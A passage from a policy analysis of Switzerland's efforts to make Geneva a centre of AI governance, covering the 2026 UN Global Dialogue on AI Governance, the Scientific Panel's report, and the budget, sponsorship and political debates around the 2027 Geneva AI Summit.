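No formal Swiss bid for a permanent seat of either body appears to be on record. This is unsurprising, since the Assembly had created no separate secretariat to bid for. The government does make such bids in other fields, and in 2025 it launched a campaign to bring the secretariat of the new science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution to Geneva. On civilian AI, the foreign policy report mentions only two meetings, the first session of the Dialogue and Switzerland's own summit in 2027.

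Switzerland was more active on military AI, which the resolution excludes. According to the same report, it successfully argued for a new UN process on the subject to take place in Geneva, where governments already discuss autonomous weapons. It also worked more closely with the UN's disarmament research institute. The new process may be a more durable gain for Geneva than the Dialogue, because the city is already the UN's main centre for disarmament talks and faces less competition from New York in that field.

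### The case for Geneva and the case for New York

Swiss officials are the most active advocates of Geneva. At AI for Good in July 2025, an official speaking for the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, called the city an ideal setting for dealing with the promises and challenges of AI. Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025) records that the official pointed to Geneva's role in international cooperation and cited the CHF 269 million package as proof of Swiss commitment.

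The practical side of this argument is convincing. Delegates who come to Geneva can meet the ITU, the standards bodies and the UN human rights office in one trip. AI for Good also attracts many people who would not travel to a diplomatic meeting. According to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026), more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries attended the summit and the WSIS events in 2025.

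New York's main advantage is that the General Assembly sits there and decides on mandates and budgets. Burkhalter (2026), in *The future of International Geneva lies in New York*, a Swissinfo article, notes that people often call Geneva the "engine room" of the multilateral system, but that it depends on political decisions taken in New York. This describes the new AI bodies well:

| Task | Who is responsible | Where |
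|---|---|---|
| Appointing the Scientific Panel | General Assembly | New York |
| Hearing the Panel's updates, up to twice a year | General Assembly | New York |
| Presenting the Panel's annual report | Scientific Panel, at the AI Dialogue | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |
| Appointing the Dialogue's co-chairs | President of the General Assembly | New York |
| Consulting governments on "common understandings" | Co-chairs of the 2027 session | Probably New York |
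| Deciding whether both bodies continue | General Assembly, at its 82nd session | New York |

The consultations on "common understandings" are the most important of these tasks for the substance of AI governance. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must seek agreement among governments on priority areas. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The July 2025 draft called for governments to negotiate a declaration, which would probably have carried more political weight. The final wording is softer, but the consultations are still the only stage at which the resolution requires an attempt at agreement between governments, and they are part of the New York session. During the same review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

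Diplomats in New York were also heavily involved in preparing the Geneva session. Both co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, are their countries' ambassadors to the UN in New York. At a consultation in Geneva organised by the ITU and Switzerland, the EU called the interaction between the two cities "key". In the same statement, *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the EU said it had already discussed the structure in New York and would submit its written contribution there.

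The arguments for Geneva and New York are compatible. Geneva is a better place to discuss technical standards or human rights with the people who work on them, while governments in New York decide whether the discussion continues and who pays for it. New York's advantage probably matters more for the AI Dialogue, because the body is new and its mandate is not yet secure.

### Shanghai and Paris

China has sought a headquarters more openly than Switzerland has. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government named Shanghai as the preferred seat. It would be a new intergovernmental organisation outside the UN resolution.

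This makes Shanghai a different kind of competitor from New York. Switzerland has mostly tried to attract meetings and strengthen agencies already in Geneva, whereas China wanted to found an institution. Rival powers have long been willing to meet in Geneva. That advantage could become more valuable if Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is right that the two countries are moving further apart, since the United States would find it hard to accept an organisation based in China. But the same divide could leave the members of a universal forum in Geneva with little to agree on.

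Paris has a less visible claim. UNESCO, which coordinated the first session with the ITU, has its headquarters there. So does the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose mostly rich member states also work together on AI policy. Neither organisation needs a new seat to gain influence over AI governance, nor does the ITU in Geneva.

### The session of 6 and 7 July 2026

The first AI Dialogue took place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition and conference centre, according to a United Nations announcement (2026). AI for Good ran at the same venue from 7 to 10 July. The sustainable development institute IISD reported that the two events and the WSIS Forum made up "Geneva Digital Week".

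According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Scientific Panel had an hour on the first day to present its report. Ministers and other government representatives then spoke for two hours, followed by an hour for companies, academics and civil society. In the afternoon, participants discussed the social and economic effects of AI in one session and unequal access to it in another. The second day covered safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and existing governance initiatives, and ended with a plenary on how the Dialogue relates to those initiatives.

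The discussions on safety and human rights ran at the same time, as did the two discussions on the first afternoon. Large delegations could split up, but a country with a single expert had to choose which to attend. This is awkward for a forum whose main promise is that every government can take part.

Switzerland was mainly a host and a supporter. Digital Watch names it as co-convener of the week's events. Albert Rösti, who heads the federal department responsible for communications (DETEC), spoke on the first day. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), he said AI governance must put people at the centre and called for the process to include more than governments. He also announced the dates of Switzerland's own summit. The government does not appear to have published what the session cost it.

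Attendance figures for the Global Dialogue differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, an article by a civil society project on digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of a meeting with the co-chairs immediately after the session, gives a lower figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. CADE's later figure may be more complete, or the two may measure different things, such as registration and attendance. Either way, turnout was high for a new forum, though much smaller than the 2025 attendance at AI for Good and the WSIS events. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported that AI for Good set a new visitor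 record in 2026.

### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel released a preliminary report a week before the session. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist. The 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, completed the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

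The central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio, quoted in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, added that commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI development. He called for a coordinated international and democratic approach.

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation with an office in Geneva, concluded from the Panel's work that AI has so far caused more human rights violations than benefits. This balance seems hard to measure precisely, but the specific concerns are easier to assess. They include discrimination, the exploitation of women and children, and data centres' use of energy and water.

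The report gave governments a common starting point that they had lacked within the UN. But it was a preliminary synthesis, and the Panel cannot make governments respond. The Panel also does not depend on Geneva for an audience. Bengio and Ressa took part in an informal briefing of the General Assembly, according to a United Nations transcript, and next year's report goes to the session in New York.

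### A summary without legal force

The co-chairs' summary was the session's main written outcome. According to CADE, recurring themes included capacity and infrastructure in developing countries, the protection of human rights and children, and cooperation between governments and other groups. Participants wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI, not only use it, and called for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

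The summary is not binding. Under the resolution, the co-chairs draft it, and governments neither negotiate nor adopt it. Xinhua's report that the Dialogue "has called for" a new global governance system therefore overstates the outcome. Individual speakers, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, called for one, but the resolution has no procedure for the Dialogue to adopt such a call. The summary can still have some influence, because the co-chairs of the New York session must take it into account in their consultations.

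Before the session, Tammsaar said it should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. A non-binding summary of a two-day discussion falls well short of that. In Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET, had described a more modest aim, a "dialogue of dialogues" at which governments and experts would exchange knowledge. The session largely achieved that.

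Participants disagreed about the Dialogue's focus before it began. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. More than 500 submissions contained requests to continue the process after July, which shows interest, but among people who had already chosen to take part.

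Criticism afterwards mostly concerned how the Dialogue works. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, NGOs and academics, discussed the session with participants at the UN's Geneva headquarters. They wanted to know more about how the organisers set the agenda and used the submissions. They also asked for inclusion beyond "symbolic participation", and pointed to the lack of finance for poorer countries. Some wanted concrete commitments, such as "red lines" that AI developers and users must not cross.

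The EU had asked in advance for a follow-up mechanism to track whether governments implement agreed principles and turn human rights commitments made in Geneva into accountability at home. The resolution contains no such mechanism, and the co-chairs could not have created one on their own authority.

### What Switzerland gained from hosting

More than 60 ministers came to Geneva for the session of a new UN process, which gave Switzerland useful visibility while other parts of the UN were moving staff out of the city. The session also helped to connect the UN's work with the Swiss summit in Geneva in 2027. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting, the co-chairs spoke of the work to be done before both the New York session and the summit, and a representative of the Swiss foreign ministry took part.

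The session brought Geneva no new organisation or permanent posts. It also gave Switzerland little control over the content, since the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, set the programme. Under the Federal Council's criteria for 2028, the Dialogue can count as an additional digital conference, but hardly as a newly established organisation.

If the General Assembly continues the Dialogue and keeps the current rotation, Geneva would be due to host it in 2028. Switzerland can offer good conditions for that session, but the Assembly will decide whether to hold it, and Switzerland has only one of the 193 votes.

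## The Geneva AI Summit of June 2027

Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027 for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It is part of a series that the United Kingdom started in 2023, outside the UN. A General Assembly resolution set the format of the AI Dialogue, but the summits have no founding text, secretariat or membership. Each host chooses the theme and the guests. The results are not binding, and participants can decline to sign the closing declaration, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in 2025.

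Hosts have used this freedom to take the series in different directions. The table draws on Dig.Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, which compares the themes of the first four summits, and UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). The latter is a set of internal Swiss documents from 2025, mostly drafts, released under freedom of information rules. UVEK and EDA are the German abbreviations for DETEC and the FDFA, the two departments preparing the summit.

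| Summit | Level | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Heads of state and government | Safety and existential risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers | Innovation and security |
| Paris, February 2025 | Heads of state and government | Economic and social uses, investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Heads of state and government | Development and inclusion |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Ministers, under the 2025 plan | Innovation and trust |

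The earlier summits had names such as "AI Safety Summit" and "AI Impact Summit". Swiss officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they chose the plainer "Geneva AI Summit" to convey inclusivity and neutrality.

### How Switzerland got the summit

AI summits have no formal procedure for choosing a host. The previous, current and next hosts consult each other as a "troika", and the current host has a say in who follows. Albert Rösti, the head of DETEC, signalled Swiss interest at Bletchley Park and again in Paris, but the choice for 2027 was India's, and other countries also wanted to host. Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024, and Switzerland co-chaired working groups for the New Delhi summit. The Swiss budget included CHF 130,000 to secure the summit for Switzerland, part of it for an exhibition stand in New Delhi.

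The main decisions followed over 14 months:

- *25 June 2025.* The Federal Council stated its intention to host, in the Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It expected no additional cost to the Confederation and asked for a detailed budget by early 2026.
- *28 January 2026.* The government confirmed that funding was secure and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).
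- *19 February 2026.* Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president for that year, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host, as reported in Dig.Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).
- *6 July 2026.* Rösti gave the dates at the AI Dialogue.
- *12 August 2026.* The Federal Council set the strategic direction and appointed a delegate.

The internal drafts give a more defensive reason for hosting than the public announcements do. UVEK and EDA wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. They also saw Gulf and European countries gaining influence by attracting international organisations. They thought a summit would help Geneva keep its position in digital policy, where they expected international cooperation to become more important.

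### Themes, intended results and leadership

The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In its August announcement, the Federal Council (2026) named two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The summit is meant to produce "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect, a goal broad enough to cover almost any outcome. An earlier brochure for sponsors was more specific and promised that working groups would make progress before the summit, in the form of declarations or agreements.

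DETEC leads the preparations through OFCOM, with support from the FDFA and the economics department. Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian physicist who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate and coordinates the overall work. She is to help shape the summit's positioning and focus, bring in senior figures from Switzerland and abroad, and prompt initiatives that the summit could launch. Her experience at CERN, which many governments finance jointly, may help with research partnerships. Her published mandate does not mention negotiating commitments with governments.

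By December 2025 the organisers had also collected more than 80 suggestions for topics from federal offices and other interested parties. The "Road to Geneva" preparatory events are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one of them, a November conference on how countries such as Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI.

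### What CHF 6 million buys

The Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at around CHF 6 million. It has not published a breakdown of that figure, but the draft budget of December 2025, which was slightly lower, shows where the money goes:

| Item | CHF |
|---|---|
| Venue, event agency, logistics, security and Swiss delegation | 2,900,000 |
| High-level sessions and catering | 600,000 |
| Communication and branding | 575,000 |
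| Themed exhibition areas and evening reception | 455,000 |
| Preparatory work, including the bid | 355,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | 488,500 |
| Total | 5,373,500 |

The Geneva summit is cheap by the standards of the series. UVEK and EDA estimated that the British summit cost about CHF 43 million and the French one about CHF 11 million. They proposed inviting ministers because inviting heads of government would add several million francs, mostly for security and protocol. They also counted on savings from holding the summit alongside AI for Good. That still seems to be the plan, since the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists the two events as running alongside each other.

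Most of the budget is for staging the event. The working groups that prepare its content were to receive CHF 85,000, less than a quarter of the CHF 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks. The budget excludes officials' working time, so the actual effort on content is larger. More worryingly, the only line for participants' costs is CHF 30,000 for the expenses of important outside speakers and panellists. In July, Rösti said that the participation of developing countries would be one of Switzerland's main concerns at the summit. Unless the organisers have found more money since, many experts from poorer countries will need another sponsor.

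Planned funding for the summit comes to CHF 5.9 million, about 42% of it from outside partners. In the December draft, DETEC offered CHF 2 million and the FDFA about CHF 1.4 million in staff time and services, both from existing budgets. Outside partners had pledged another CHF 2.5 million, of which CHF 750,000 was only a verbal promise at the time. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the Confederation was planning nearly CHF 6 million, but this is the total cost, including the partners' contributions.

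The partners include cantons, companies, foundations, civil society institutions and universities. The canton of Geneva promised support in 2025 but could not yet say how much. Neither the canton nor the city appears to have announced a contribution since.

Entry to the core summit is by invitation only, and the catering budget was for about 2,200 people. The number of places a sponsor receives depends on how much it pays. A "gold" partner paying at least CHF 250,000 was offered six places, a seat on a panel in the official programme and two invitations to a VIP dinner. The cheapest package started at CHF 5,000 and included one place.

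The Federal Council has since said that sponsors will have no influence on the strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The offer is compatible with that promise if officials choose the topics and governments negotiate the results. But a panel seat still gives a company a public platform and access to ministers that an NGO with the same expertise might not be able to afford.

### The action plan of digitalswitzerland

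The business association digitalswitzerland is coordinating a non-governmental "Swiss AI Action Plan" with 23 actions. Its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) presents the plan as a contribution to the debate on Switzerland's AI future and international position. The association is discussing and refining the actions at events before the summit, including its own forum in September 2026 and the World Economic Forum in early 2027, and is looking for organisations to carry them out. It is also planning a campaign to improve AI skills and a large side event at the summit, provisionally called the "Swiss/Global Hub for Trustworthy AI", to connect Swiss organisations with major international ones.

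digitalswitzerland's members include universities and public bodies, but it mainly speaks for companies that develop or use digital technology. DETEC and the FDFA listed it under the private sector in their 2025 draft. It says it wants Switzerland "and its members" to make the most of the summit. This is a legitimate aim for an association, and better AI skills would benefit many people outside it. Its influence over the official programme is unclear. It calls itself an official partner that can contribute directly to shaping the summit, but the government rules out any influence by sponsors on the agenda. The terms of the partnership do not appear to be public.

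### What the summit should achieve

Rösti has the most commercial view of the summit's purpose. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that he told the digitalswitzerland forum on 15 September 2026 that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. He assigned innovation mainly to business and research, and trust to the state. *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that in July he had called for international AI regulation, but within as lean a framework as possible.

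Two days before that call, the same minister had put human rights first at the AI Dialogue for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that Switzerland chaired in 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, and he warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. A programme can include both priorities, but they would conflict if, for example, an investor that Switzerland wanted to attract sold surveillance technology.

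In *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the publicly funded Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), Thomas Schneider of OFCOM emphasises diplomacy. He explains what is at stake for a country that wants to mediate fairly between the major powers and present its own regulation as a middle way. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that held a consultation on the summit at the government's invitation, suggested that the summit produce practical results as well as a political outcome. Swiss researchers and companies would develop tools that other countries, especially developing ones, could use. This would also serve the commercial aim, and it would not require the major powers to agree.

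#### Severe risks

In the autumn session of 2026, the Social Democratic member of parliament Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion on severe AI risks. It would require the Federal Council to use the summit to start a process towards an international agreement on the most capable AI systems that is legally binding and as ambitious as possible. The Federal Council shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

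A second initiative, a parliamentary motion, has been better received. Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Councillors from every parliamentary group want the summit to focus on global AI risks. They ask Switzerland to take the lead on minimum standards for the most capable models. Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician who supports the motion, wrote on 25 November that the government had hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. A motion binds the government only if both chambers adopt it.

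The government's different answers suggest it is willing to work on standards but not to commit to seeking a treaty. This position is cautious but understandable, since a host cannot make the United States or China negotiate. It also resembles the Federal Council's earlier refusal to pursue a Geneva Convention for digitalisation.

Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, argues that developers still largely test their own models, and that rules will not last without independent measurement. He proposes turning the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity into a testing body for AI whose findings are accepted internationally. He wants Geneva to become the place where governments negotiate rules for the largest AI risks, as Basel is for banking. He also wants a decentralised "CERN for AI", to which Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model Apertus and the supercomputer Alps.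 The testing body is the most practical of these ideas because Switzerland could start it alone, though other countries would have to recognise its results and developers would have to give it access to their models.

Companies also want to be heard in parliament. Almost 30 of its 246 members founded a group on AI in October, with support from the American software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI. According to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026), the group wants to bring practical experience of AI into parliament before the summit and the start of consultations on Switzerland's own AI rules.

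#### Existing organisations

DiploFoundation, the NGO that runs the Geneva Internet Platform, wants less new regulation than Andrey does. Its *AI Summit in Geneva* argues that existing law on intellectual property, data, human rights and trade already covers many effects of AI, but that governments often lack the will to apply it. The summit should therefore, in Diplo's view, help existing organisations do their work rather than create new structures. Diplo also cites the Swiss principle of subsidiarity, that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, and wants communities to develop AI from their own knowledge. It blames "doomer" narratives about existential risk for low public trust in AI, particularly in the United States.

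Much of this argument is sensible for ordinary uses of AI, because existing rules already cover a hospital or employer that uses a discriminatory system. It is weaker for the most capable models, because the rules Diplo lists do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The Scientific Panel's warning about inadequate safeguards also makes it hard to treat severe risks as mainly a matter of narrative.

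Diplo has an interest in the outcome. The FDFA and OFCOM, which are preparing the summit, also support Diplo's Geneva Internet Platform, and the article promotes Diplo's own training and monitoring services. The article's preference for existing organisations also suits Switzerland, which already hosts many of them. The article is therefore not an independent assessment of what Switzerland should do, although these interests do not make its argument wrong, and Diplo has held similar views on internet governance for years.

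### The handover to the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) will host the next summit in 2028. Under the troika custom, Switzerland can expect to be consulted, but the UAE will choose the theme and the guests. Priorities can change quickly in this series, which moved from a focus on safety at Bletchley Park to investment pledges in Paris in only 15 months. A Swiss emphasis on human rights could fade as quickly, since the UAE does not belong to the Freedom Online Coalition.

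A host can therefore secure mainly what it pays for itself or hands to an organisation that works between summits. The British government set up and funded an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and the institute survived the summits' change of theme. A Swiss testing body could also last, and the ITU or the standards organisations in Geneva could take on technical work that the summit starts. A treaty process would need a group of governments prepared to continue it after June 2027, whatever the UAE puts on the agenda of its own summit.
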